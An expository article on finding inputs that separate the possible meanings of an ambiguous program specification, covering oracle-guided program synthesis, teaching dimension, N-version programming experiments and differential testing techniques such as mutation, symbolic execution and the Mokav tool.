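# Test inputs that tell apart the possible meanings of an ambiguous specification

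## What an ambiguous specification leaves open, and how an input can settle it

A *specification* describes what a programmer, or a language model that writes code, should build. It may be a text, a set of examples, or both. Specifications in ordinary language often leave something open, so two people can follow the same text faithfully and write programs that behave differently. One way to find out which behaviour the author wants is to look for a *distinguishing input*, an input on which the two programs give different results, and ask the author which result is right. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, were computing distinguishing inputs by 2010, and some tools for code written by language models now use the same idea.

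Here, a program is a procedure that takes an input, such as a list of numbers, and always returns the same output for the same input.

### Three ways to remove duplicates

The request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" doesn't say whether to keep one copy of a repeated number. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a program that keeps one copy returns [1,2,3,4], while a program that removes every repeated number returns [1,3,4]. Lahiri (2026) uses this example in *Intent Formalization* to show how much such a request leaves open, and says that a typical language model writes the version that keeps one copy. A user who wanted [1,3,4] then has a program that runs without an error but does the wrong thing. The example comes from Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, who took it from HumanEval, a popular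 set of Python programming problems, where the programmer wanted [1,3,4].

"Keep one copy" is still an incomplete instruction, because the result depends on which copy the program keeps. If it keeps the later 2 and drops the earlier one, the result is [1,3,2,4]. The University of Texas at Austin's *Remove-duplicates*, a manual page for a function in the Lisp family of programming languages, uses the same list as its example and gives 1, 3, 2, 4. Wolfram's *DeleteDuplicates* keeps the first copy. The documentation of pandas, a Python library for data analysis, describes a single function with an option to keep the first copy (the default), the last copy, or none.

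Each of the three is an *interpretation*, meaning one complete way of settling what the specification leaves open. Two interpretations are the same if they imply the same output for every input, however they are phrased. An interpretation is *reasonable* if a competent reader could hold it without contradicting the specification or ordinary practice. The option in pandas is decent evidence that keep-first, keep-last and keep-none are all reasonable. Always returning an empty list is not reasonable, even though an empty list contains no duplicates. Experiments differ in how they decide which interpretations are reasonable. The *intended interpretation* is the one the author wants, or would choose if asked, since many authors have never thought about which copy to keep.

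The table gives the output of each interpretation on four inputs.

| Input | Keep first | Keep last | Keep none |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] |
| [1,2,2,3] | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] | [1,3] |
| [1,2,1,2] | [1,2] | [1,2] | empty list |
| [1,2,3,2,4] | [1,2,3,4] | [1,3,2,4] | [1,3,4] |

All three interpretations give the same output on [1,2,3], or on any other list without a repeated number, so an author who confirms that output hasn't shown which interpretation they meant. The list [1,2,2,3] separates keep-none from the other two, but keep-first and keep-last return the same list. They also match on [1,2,1,2], even though the copies are no longer adjacent. On [1,2,3,2,4] all three outputs differ, so the author can identify the intended interpretation by choosing the correct output.

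### Candidates, equivalence and preconditions

A *candidate* is a program proposed as an implementation of the specification. Several candidates can implement the same interpretation. For example, the keep-first program in Lahiri is a single line that uses a built-in Python data structure, while a beginner would more likely write a loop that copies each number into a new list unless it is already there. The two programs look very different but return the same result for every list of integers. Programs that return the same result on every input are *behaviourally equivalent*. No question about outputs can tell them apart, and an author who cares only about outputs has no need to distinguish them.

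Establishing equivalence is another matter. No general method decides it for arbitrary programs, as Bergadano and Gunetti (1996), in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, point out. In practice researchers run both programs on a finite set of inputs and compare. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, call two programs $P$ and $P'$ indistinguishable with respect to a test set $T$ when

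$$\forall x \in T:\; P(x) = P'(x).$$

This is much weaker than behavioural equivalence. If $T$ contains only [1,2,3], then keep-first and keep-none are equivalent on $T$.

The two keep-first programs do behave differently on a list whose elements are themselves lists. The loop works as before, but the one-line version stops with an error because its data structure cannot hold lists as keys. The request was about integers, so this difference doesn't affect whether either program meets it. A *precondition* is a condition that an input must meet for the specification to apply to it. Here the precondition is that the input be a list of integers. The Lisp manual page also gives a precondition, that the argument must be a string or a proper list. Two candidates can differ on an input that breaks the precondition, but that difference is not evidence that the specification is ambiguous about the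 inputs it covers.

### An input without an answer

An ordinary software test pairs an input with the output the program should return, so whoever writes the test must already know the right output. Finding a distinguishing input doesn't require knowing the right output, because anyone can run a keep-first program and a keep-none program on [1,2,3,2,4] and see that the results differ.

Deciding which result is right requires an *oracle*, which is a person, a reference program or a model that supplies the right output for an input. Lahiri argues that when the question is what somebody wants, the user is the only oracle. Bergadano and Gunetti met the same difficulty thirty years earlier. They wrote that if nobody has a precise account of the desired behaviour, the correct program is "the one the tester has in mind", a concept they did not find very informative.

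People also make mistakes in this role. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn in *Choose, Don't Label* that the example outputs users supply are often wrong or miss what the user meant. Their tool instead offers a few descriptions of behaviour and lets the user pick one.

A general statement about the output is an alternative to a concrete case. Endres and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write *postconditions*, conditions that must hold after a program has run, for the duplicates problem. The one that matches the programmer's intent requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. Such a condition covers all inputs, which no single example can do, but it is easy to misjudge. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this one. Lahiri closes this gap by also requiring every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the result. The postcondition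 that GPT-4 wrote for the keep-one-copy reading is weaker still, since it requires only that the input and output contain equally many distinct numbers. A program that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it. With the concrete list, the programmer only has to say whether [1,2,3,4] or [1,3,4] is right.

### Detecting, asking and checking

Distinguishing inputs serve three purposes, and they need an oracle to different degrees.

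An ambiguity can be detected before anyone has decided which meaning is right. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) produced five formal versions of each of 64 requirements for hemodialysis equipment and compared them with a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas. The versions disagreed for 12 of the requirements. One recurring cause was overlapping number ranges. For example, one requirement sets a threshold for detecting air at flow rates from 0 to 200 millilitres per minute, and the next sets one for rates from 200 to 400, so a rate of exactly 200 falls under both. An engineer who sees the value 200 knows that the text needs work, even if no one has decided what the threshold there should be. After a round of clarification, the disagreements fell to zero. This is good evidence that the new wording is less ambiguous to the system that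 formalizes it, but weaker evidence that it matches what the engineers want, because five formal versions can agree on a wrong threshold.

Finding out which meaning is intended requires an oracle. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a pipeline that ends with two candidate translations of a sentence into logic. In one example, the two differ only when the element that a program inserts is null (has no value). The pipeline generates this case, and the user decides whether the intended specification allows it. In the experiments, an automatic oracle with access to the correct answer replaced the user, so the results do not measure how well people handle such questions.

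If there are more than two candidates, a tool can keep asking questions. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) calls a set of candidates ambiguous if it contains two programs that give different outputs on some input, and its method asks questions until all the remaining programs are equivalent. TiCoder, a tool that asks programmers to approve or reject proposed tests, also asks about tests on which candidates disagree.

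Once the author has answered, the input [1,2,3,2,4] and the answer [1,3,4] form an ordinary test that a team can run against every future version of the program. Lahiri reports that the tests developers approved in a TiCoder study stayed in use as regression tests, which programmers rerun after each change to catch broken behaviour. If a language model later rewrites the function and uses keep-first, this test will fail, whereas a test built on [1,2,3], which has no duplicates, would pass.

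### Why the answers alone never single out a program

Suppose the author has said that [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4]. We can conclude that the author wants keep-none only because we listed just three possibilities. Without a restriction like this, no finite number of answers identifies a program.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the inputs that the author has answered, and let $P$ be a program that gives the right output on all of them. There are infinitely many lists of integers, so some list $z$ is not among the $x_i$. For every integer $k$, let $P_k$ be the program that returns the one-element list $[k]$ on input $z$ and does whatever $P$ does on any other input. Every $P_k$ agrees with all the answers so far, but any two of them differ on $z$, so infinitely many different behaviours fit the answers. The author can answer for $z$ as well, which rules out all but at most one of the $P_k$, but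 some other list is still unanswered, and the same construction applies to it.

Edward Moore proved a version of this in 1956 for finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of internal states and move between them as inputs arrive. He showed that for any finite experiment on a machine, there are other machines that would have produced the same record but that a further experiment could distinguish from it (quoted and explained in Fields, 2012, *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*). A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a box with a light and two buttons. After an hour of pressing, one button seems to turn the light on and the other seems to turn it off. The record fits a machine that does just that, but it also fits one that does something else after four presses of the "on" button in a row, if nobody tried four.

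The answers alone do not exclude the programs $P_k$. There is a good reason to leave them out, since nobody who wants duplicates removed has a secret exception for one particular list, but that reason comes from a judgement about what people plausibly want.

Once somebody has made that judgement, finitely many answers can be enough. In the lecture's example, a machine's behaviour can be discovered if the machine can be reset and there is a known upper limit on its number of states, because only finitely many machines are left to tell apart. For programs, if there are $m$ candidates, no two of them behaviourally equivalent, and one behaves as the author intends, then at most $m-1$ correct answers are needed to identify it, provided that someone can find the inputs. This is because, as long as two candidates remain, some input separates them, and a correct answer on that input eliminates at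 least one. For the three ways of removing duplicates, the bound is two answers, but the answer on [1,2,3,2,4] is enough to identify the intended one.

Bergadano and Gunetti define a set of tests as adequate for a program only with respect to a stated set of alternative programs. Such tests expose every error only if the alternatives include a correct program. They want the programmer to supply the alternatives because likely errors differ from problem to problem.

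### When the intended interpretation is missing

Richter and Papadakis write the feasible interpretations of a description $d$ as a set,

$$I(d) = \{P_1, P_2, \dots\}, \qquad P^* \in I(d),$$

where $P^*$ is the intended program. The statement on the right is an assumption, and it can fail outright: an author may write "remove duplicates" and want something that no competent reader would get from those words. More often the trouble is practical. Nobody has the whole of $I(d)$ at hand, a tool works with a finite list of candidates, and $P^*$ is not on it.

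Suppose the author wants each number once, in ascending order. The author's answer for [1,2,3,2,4] is [1,2,3,4], which matches keep-first and rules out keep-last and keep-none, so the procedure stops with the wrong program. The list [4,1,4,2] would have exposed the mistake, since keep-first returns [4,1,2] and the author wants [1,2,4]. But no candidate sorts, so nothing directs the search towards such a list. Nobody would notice the gap until the author gave an answer that matched no candidate.

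Some authors do not care about the order. A Python recipe by Tim Peters, for example, guarantees only the distinct items in arbitrary order. Such an author would accept either [1,2,3,4] or [1,3,2,4], and a question that forces a choice between them adds a requirement the author never had.

In the worst case, all the generated programs interpret the specification the same way. Richter and Papadakis describe a benchmark problem that asks for the maximum value in a list of numbers and strings. Over repeated attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, while the benchmark's tests expect the largest integer. A tool that compared those programs would have found no distinguishing input on this point, and so would have had no question to ask.

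## Computing distinguishing inputs with a solver: the program synthesizer of 2010

A finite set of answers can identify a program only if the set of possible programs is limited first. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010), Jha, Gulwani and colleagues set that limit with a library of building blocks and used a solver to find the inputs that still needed an answer. The paper later won a Most Influential Paper award from the software engineering conference where it appeared. Jha's doctoral thesis, *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION* (2011), gives the method in full.

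The team had two uses in mind. The first was short programs that manipulate the individual bits of a number, such as "turn off the rightmost run of 1s", which changes 01101100 to 01100000. Writing this request as a logical formula requires nested statements about bit positions, but almost anyone can give the right output for a particular string. The second use was malware deliberately written to be unreadable. The code completely determines its own behaviour, but analysing it is impractical, while running it on an input is easy. Both uses have an oracle, either a person or the malware itself, that can give the output for a single input, but neither has a usable specification of the whole program.

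### Programs as wirings

The user supplies a library of components, such as addition or bitwise AND, each with a formula that relates its inputs to its output. A program has no loops and uses every component exactly once, one per line, so a user who expects to need two additions puts two copies of the addition component in the library. The library can also contain unneeded components, because a program can ignore the values they compute. A finite library allows only a finite number of programs.

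Samanta's lecture slides, *Constraint-based Search, Part II*, show how to represent a program as a list of numbers. The example program finds the lowest 0 bit of a bit string and outputs a 1 in that position and 0s elsewhere, so 00100101 gives 00000010. Its library has three components: one adds 1, NOT flips every bit, and AND keeps a 1 only where both inputs have one. Location 0 is the program's input, and locations 1 to 3 are its lines.

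| Component | Placed on line | Reads from |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NOT | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 3 | 1 and 2 |

The numbers in the table describe the whole program, and $L$ denotes any such list of numbers. In a well-formed program, no two components share a line, and each component reads only from earlier locations. A further constraint requires variables with the same location to have the same value. Together with the components' formulas, these constraints form one formula, $\varphi(L, x, y)$, which is true exactly when $L$ describes a well-formed program that returns $y$ on input $x$.

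An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a formula about numbers, bit strings or other data and searches for values that make it true. It can also prove that none exist. Given $\varphi$ and the example $x=2$, $y=4$, the solver can search for a program by looking for a suitable wiring $L$. This works because every component comes with a formula and there are no loops. Programs in ordinary languages need other search techniques.

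### The solver's query

Let $E$ be the set of examples so far, each an input $\alpha$ with its correct output $\beta$. A program fits the examples if

$$\mathrm{Behave}_E(L) \;=\; \bigwedge_{(\alpha,\beta)\in E} \varphi(L,\alpha,\beta).$$

The procedure starts with one arbitrary input, which the oracle labels with the right output. The solver then finds a program $L$ that fits. Next, with $L$ fixed, it searches for an input $x$ that satisfies

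$$\exists L', y, y' :\;\; \mathrm{Behave}_E(L') \,\wedge\, \varphi(L,x,y) \,\wedge\, \varphi(L',x,y') \,\wedge\, y \neq y'.$$

In words, a second program $L'$ also fits all the examples but gives a different output on $x$. If the solver finds such an input, the oracle provides the correct output and the synthesizer adds the pair to $E$. This rules out at least one of the two programs, or both if neither output was correct. The solver then looks for a new program that fits the larger set, and the loop repeats. When no such $x$ exists, every program that fits the examples is behaviourally equivalent to $L$.

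The condition $y \neq y'$ limits oracle queries to inputs on which the two candidate programs give different outputs. For example, swapping lines 1 and 2 in the table above changes the wiring but not the behaviour, so the solver can't use the result as the second candidate.

The query is also easier to solve because the solver only has to determine whether a suitable program, input and two outputs exist. Synthesis from a complete specification requires a program that is right *for all* inputs, and combining "there exists" with "for all" makes the problem much harder. The 2010 method leaves any check over all inputs to the end.

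### A small example by hand

Suppose the only example is $f(2)=4$, and the candidates are $x+2$, $2x$ and $x^2$. All three fit.

| Input | $x+2$ | $2x$ | $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Suppose the author wants $2x$. If the solver picks $x+2$ first, it may return 0 as the distinguishing input, with $2x$ or $x^2$ as the rival. The author answers 0, which eliminates $x+2$. The remaining two agree only on the integers 0 and 2, so the next query must return a different input. If it returns 3, the author answers 6, which leaves only $2x$, and one more query to the solver confirms that no rival is left.

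If the solver had returned 3 first, one answer would have been enough. But the formula requires only that two programs differ on the input, so both 0 and 3 satisfy it. Later interactive tools added rules for choosing the more informative input.

A real library often allows more programs than its user has in mind. With the constant 2, one adder and one multiplier, the solver can build all three candidates, but it can also build $2+2$, which returns 4 on every input and so fits $f(2)=4$. The input 3 happens to separate that program from the others too.

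### A run on bit strings

Jha traces the team's tool, Brahma, on the task of turning off the rightmost run of 1s. The user first gives the input 01011 with the output 01000. Brahma generates $(x+1)\,\&\,(x-1)$, where & stands for AND, and then finds another program that fits the example, $(x+1)\,\&\,x$. The two differ on 00000, where the first returns 00001 and the second returns 00000. The user answers 00000, which rules out the first program.

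The rival then survives two more examples, 00101 and 01111, although it is wrong. It clears the run of 1s only if the run reaches the right-hand end of the string, and in every example up to that point the run did reach the end, or there was no run at all. The next input, 00110, exposes the error: the user wants 00000 and the program returns 00110. After seven examples a single behaviour is left, implemented by

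$$(((x-1)\,|\,x)+1)\,\&\,x,$$

where | stands for OR. Few programmers would come up with this expression unaided, yet the user only had to clear some 1s by hand in seven short strings.

### What the guarantee depends on

If the library can express the intended program and the oracle answers correctly, the remaining program is correct. The intended program agrees with every correct answer, so no answer eliminates it. When the loop ends, all programs that fit the answers are equivalent, and the intended program is one of them. The loop must end if there are finitely many inputs, as with bit strings of fixed length, because each round uses a new input.

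This argument fails if the user gives a wrong answer. The procedure never removes an example from $E$, so one mistake can permanently exclude the intended program.

An inadequate library breaks it too, in one of two ways. Jha's adviser, Sanjit Seshia, also describes both in *Sciduction* (2012). In the harmless case, no program fits the examples any more. If the library offers only the three candidates above and the author wants $2^x$, none of them gives $f(3)=8$, and the tool reports that the components are insufficient. In the other case, the tool returns a wrong program that fits every answer, as keep-first did for the author who wanted each number once in ascending order.

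The final correctness check is for this second case. The method assumes a *validation oracle*, separate from the one that labels inputs, which determines whether a whole program is the desired one. The tool consults it once, when a single behaviour remains. If the validator rejects the program, the tool reports that the components are insufficient, since they can't produce any other behaviour that fits the examples. The user then has to add components and run the tool again.

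Validation is also the most demanding step. For malware, the validator can be a person or a tool that checks whether two programs are equivalent. For the bit-manipulating programs it was the user, who had to judge code that even experts find obscure. Jha argues that the check matters little in practice, because inadequate libraries were revealed in the experiments when no program fitted the examples, not by the validator. Jha concludes that without a validator one may treat the surviving program as correct "for all practical purposes". The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a small set of known problems. *Sciduction* lists finding a general way to check that a library is adequate as an open problem.

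### Examples and run times

Jha reports 25 tasks, 22 of them from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of bit-manipulation tricks. A standard library of simple operations was enough for nine of these 22. For the other 13, the user had to suggest more components, and in 12 of those cases the tool took less than 20 seconds to determine that the standard library was inadequate. With an adequate library, the tool solved all 22 tasks, using 3 to 13 examples for each. It solved 17 of them in under half a minute each. The slowest, finding the next higher number with the same count of 1 bits, took 272 seconds.

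These results come from a hybrid version of Brahma. Its first four inputs are random except for the last two bits, which run through 00, 01, 10 and 11, because the rightmost bits matter most in functions of this kind. The solver chooses the rest. Letting the solver choose every input generally took fewer examples but more time on the larger tasks. For instance, synthesizing a program that rounds a number up to the next power of 2 took 1,108 seconds that way and about 187 with the hybrid. According to *Syntia*, a later paper on deobfuscation, finding distinguishing inputs is the most computationally demanding part of the approach.

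With entirely random inputs, the synthesizer needed between 5 and 25 examples, was slower on every task, and did not solve the power-of-2 task within an hour.

The other three tasks were deobfuscation problems, with the unreadable program itself as the oracle.

| Task | Inputs chosen by the solver | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two network addresses | 3 examples, 1.4 s | 9 examples, 24.3 s |
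| Multiply by 45 | 2 examples, 5.3 s | 4 examples, 12.0 s |
| Select a mail command | 5 examples, 0.5 s | No result before the time limit |

*Sciduction* reports less than half a second for each of the first two tasks, so the exact times deserve less weight than the number of examples.

The mail task, which Jha adapted from the MyDoom worm, best shows why the choice of input matters. The program returns a different text for each of the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and nothing for any other number. A random 32-bit integer has about one chance in four billion of being, say, 2. The solver found one input for each of the five possible outputs.

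Two examples were enough for the multiplication task because the library contained only operations that appeared in the obfuscated code, including addition and bit shifts but not multiplication. The synthesized program shifts the number left by two places and adds the original, which gives $5x$, then shifts $5x$ left by three places and adds $5x$, which gives $45x$. Picking operations from the code was a sensible guess about what the program does, and it ruled out many candidate programs that would otherwise have had to be ruled out with examples.

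All of these programs are small. The longest of the 22 bit-manipulating programs has 12 lines. The number of possible wirings grows exponentially with the number of components.

### How counterexamples differ

If a complete specification exists, a synthesizer can correct its errors without anyone's help. In *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, the synthesizer generates a program that fits the examples so far, and a verifier searches for an input on which that program violates the specification. This input, called a counterexample, is added to the examples, and the synthesizer tries again. *Component-based Synthesis Applied to Bitvector Programs* (Gulwani, Jha and colleagues, 2010) uses the same kind of component library, with a logical specification of the desired program instead of an input-output oracle.

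In the lecture *Formal Inductive Synthesis*, Seshia (2016) works through the example of a function $f(x,y)$ that returns the larger of two numbers. The specification requires $f(x,y)$ to be at least $x$, at least $y$, and equal to one of them.

1. The synthesizer proposes $f=x$, and the verifier returns the counterexample (0,1).
2. It proposes $f=y$, and the verifier returns (1,0).
3. It proposes the constant 1, which is right on both examples, and the verifier returns (0,0).
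4. It proposes "if $x \le y$ then $y$, else $x$", which the verifier accepts.

With distinguishing inputs, nobody would have to write that specification. The solver would find that $f=x$ and $f=y$ both fit but differ on (0,1), and a person would give 1 as the answer there. The method requires asking the oracle a question in every round.

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, put the two kinds of query side by side. They treat a program $c$ as the set of its input-output pairs, and the library as a class $\mathcal{C}$ of such sets. A counterexample query, $q_{\mathrm{ce}}(c)$, asks for an example showing that $c$ violates the specification. A distinguishing-input query, $q_{\mathrm{diff}}(X,c)$, starts from a finite set of examples $X \subseteq c$ and asks whether there is another program in the class that fits them:

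$$\exists\, c' \in \mathcal{C}:\quad X \subseteq c' \;\text{ and }\; c' \neq c.$$

If so, the reply contains $c'$ and an example that belongs to exactly one of $c$ and $c'$.

Unlike a counterexample, which proves that the current program is wrong, a distinguishing input proves only that the examples leave a choice between programs, and the current one may still be right. A solver can answer $q_{\mathrm{diff}}$ from the library and the examples alone, and a separate query then establishes the correct output. This is useful for an ambiguous request in ordinary language, which lacks the complete specification that a verifier would need.

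### The fewest examples that can be enough

How many examples does it take to identify a program in a finite class? Learning theory has a measure for this, the *teaching dimension*, which Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns introduced. Imagine a teacher who knows the target program and picks the most helpful examples. For each target, take the smallest set of examples that no other program in the class fits. The teaching dimension is the size of that set for the hardest target:

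$$TD(\mathcal{C}) \;=\; \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|,$$

where $T(c)$ contains every sequence of examples that singles out $c$.

If the candidates are again $x+2$, $2x$ and $x^2$, and the teacher may use only the inputs 2, 0 and −1, the teaching dimension is 2. The example $f(0)=2$ singles out $x+2$, and $f(-1)=-2$ singles out $2x$. But $x^2$ agrees with $2x$ at 0 and with $x+2$ at −1, so the teacher needs examples at both 0 and −1 to identify it. If the teacher may also use the input 3, one example is enough for any of the three functions, and the dimension falls to 1.

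Jha and Seshia state that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of counterexamples that counterexample-guided synthesis needs for an arbitrary program in the class. The bound holds when the counterexamples have to identify the program by themselves, as in the 2010 procedure, whose loop stops only when the examples have excluded every rival. It can fail when there is a verifier, because the verifier's acceptance ends the search even if rivals still fit the examples. Suppose the candidates are $x^2$, $x+2$ and $2x$, the inputs are 2, 0 and −1, and the synthesizer always proposes $x^2$ first. If $x^2$ is the target, the verifier accepts it at once. If the target is $x+2$, the only possible counterexample is 0, and its correct output identifies the target. The same is true of $2x$ and the input −1. The synthesizer therefore never needs more than one counterexample, although the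 teaching dimension is 2.

Finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is hard even in a finite class of programs. Jha and Seshia prove this using *set cover*, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every element of a given collection. The elements here are the wrong programs, and each input corresponds to the set of wrong programs it exposes. With $x^2$ as the target, the input 0 exposes $x+2$ and the input −1 exposes $2x$, so the two inputs together cover both programs. Any set-cover problem can be written this way, so minimizing the number of queries is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The 2010 procedure accepts any input that eliminates at least one program, without trying to minimize the number of queries. In Jha's experiments, it usually finished within about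 ten examples.

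## Finding inputs on which two ordinary programs differ

The 2010 synthesizer could leave its search to a solver because every component came with a formula. Ordinary code has loops, library calls and rounding, so people usually look for distinguishing inputs by running both programs and comparing the results, a method called *differential testing*. A large early trial came from reliability researchers studying how often separately written programs fail together.

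### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*N-version programming* is a way of making software more reliable. Several teams implement the same specification separately, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them give. The argument for it assumes that the programs fail independently. Under that assumption, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand both fail on only one input in a million.

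In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, evaluates fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with each other. They received fifteen worked examples, and a program counted as finished once it passed 200 random tests.

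The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a "gold" program, which had been tested on several million cases in an earlier study. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and even one difference counted as a failure. The runs used fifteen computers between May and September 1984.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But the failures overlapped far more than independence allows. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which program $i$ fails. With independent failures, the chance that no program fails on a random input is $P_0$, and the chance that exactly one fails is $P_1$:

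$$P_0=\prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = P_0\sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is $1-P_0-P_1$. At the observed failure rates, this is about 126 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Their count is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number.

They found 45 faults, and about half of them involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of the two cases. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. The researchers believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity, because they had already rewritten the passages that the earlier study had shown to be unclear. So even a carefully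 revised specification leads to many disagreements between programs, and most of them are caused by mistakes.

The result also makes agreement between versions weaker evidence that their output is correct. Some engineers had proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on a large number of inputs and accepting the output whenever they matched. This method misses any mistake that leads both versions to the same wrong output. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had originally made a fairly modest claim about one application, and had not said that N-version programming never works.

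Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran the 48 programs on a million inputs. 27 never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. Changing the language or the tool did not eliminate the shared failures.

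The most common fault concerned the circle conditions. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For the points (0,0), (2,0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle has radius 1, while the circle through all three has radius 5.05. If the given radius is 2, the points fit, but the faulty programs return the opposite answer.

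Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their account of the circle fault describes a mistake in geometry, which doesn't really support this. They also found that voting helps despite the overlap, with the average number of failures falling from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst group still failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same fault outvote the third.

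### When correct programs disagree

In the earlier study, some programs appeared to fail only because they did the same arithmetic in a different order. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order can change the last digit of the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a program then checks whether the sum is greater than 0.6, the answer is yes for the first order and no for the second.

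Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student a function that compares numbers with limited precision, so that nearly equal numbers count as equal. This makes such disagreements rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because the tolerance only moves the point at which rounding matters. Suppose numbers count as equal when they differ by less than 0.000001. A program that computes 1.0000009999 treats the result as equal to 1, while a program that computes 1.0000010001 treats it as greater than 1. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that there is no general way to guarantee that programs will decide alike if they base decisions on comparisons of finite-precision results, even if every program is a sound implementation.

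The agents' programs included a case of this kind. Two of the fifteen conditions require a program to check whether an angle is far enough from 180 degrees. The reference program compares the angle with a limit below 180, while some programs written by a Gemini model compare 360 degrees minus the angle with the matching limit above 180. The two checks are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function's tolerance is relative, so it allows larger differences between larger numbers. To exaggerate, suppose the tolerance is 1% and the limits are 100 and 260 degrees. An angle of 98.5 degrees is 1.5% below its limit, so it counts as smaller. The corresponding 261.5 degrees is only about 0.6% above 260, so it counts as equal, and the condition fails. Ron and colleagues class this as an ambiguity in the specification because the text doesn't specify which angle to use.

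### One pair of functions, four kinds of search

A user might request a program that, given positive whole numbers n and k, returns 1 if n items make an odd number of complete groups of k, and 0 if they make an even number. Here are two candidates in Python.

```python
def float_version(n, k):
    return int(n / k) % 2

def integer_version(n, k):
    return (n // k) % 2
```

The pair follows an example in *Mokav* (Etemadi, Su and colleagues, 2024), where two versions of a program differ only by an extra slash. In Python, `/` produces a floating-point number, which has 53 significant binary digits, while `//` produces an exact whole number. For valid inputs with n below $2^{53}$, about nine quadrillion, rounding never pushes the quotient up to the next whole number, so the functions agree. They differ when n = 9,007,199,254,740,993 ($2^{53}+1$) and k = 1. The float version rounds n down by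 one and returns 0, while the integer version returns 1.

*Random generation* draws inputs from some distribution, runs both functions on them and compares the results. It takes little compute and needs no knowledge of the code, but whether it finds a difference depends on the distribution. If n is at most 1,000, no number of trials will find one. If n and k are both uniform between 1 and $10^{18}$, the quotient is usually small, so the functions still agree on practically every input. With k fixed at 1 and n drawn from the same range, they disagree about half the time, because the float version returns 0 for every quotient above $2^{53}$.

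Many test generators aim for *coverage*, which means running every branch of the code at least once. Coverage doesn't help here because neither function has a branch, so the first input already covers everything.

*Type-aware mutation* starts from valid example inputs, called seeds, and changes them in ways that suit their type. For example, a number becomes a nearby number, and a list gains or loses an element. This keeps most inputs well formed, which is hard to do with random generation when the data is structured. However, mutation is poor at reaching inputs far from the seeds. Starting from n = 10 and k = 3, reaching a difference in steps of one would take quadrillions of changes to n. From the seed n = $10^{18}$ and k = 1, subtracting one from n is enough. Mutation can also find differences outside the range the request covers, which is positive numbers only. Starting from n = 1 and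 k = 2, two subtractions give n = −1, where the float version returns 0 and the integer version returns 1.

*Symbolic execution* runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values and records the conditions under which it takes each path. To compare two programs, a tester writes a small wrapper that calls both on the same symbolic input and asserts that the outputs match. For each pair of paths, a solver looks for values that satisfy both sets of conditions and make the outputs differ. This works very well for finding differences that occur only in rare cases. If one program behaves differently only when n equals 73,905, the solver can take that number from the condition in the code, while random testing would probably miss it.

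The method has trouble with loops, because each possible number of repetitions is a separate path, so tools typically stop after a fixed number. It also needs an accurate model of every operation. A tool that treats `n / k` as an exact fraction would wrongly report that the two functions above agree on all positive inputs. A tool that models floating-point rounding can find the difference, but the resulting formulas are much harder to solve.

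A *language model* can also look for an input on which two programs differ. Mokav, a tool by Etemadi and colleagues, takes two versions of a program and one example input on which they agree. It then works as follows.

1. It runs both versions on the example and records any value that a variable takes in one version but never in the other.
2. It prompts the model with both programs, a short description of each, the example, its output and the recorded values, and requests inputs on which the outputs will differ.
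3. It runs both programs on the proposed inputs and stops if one of them works.
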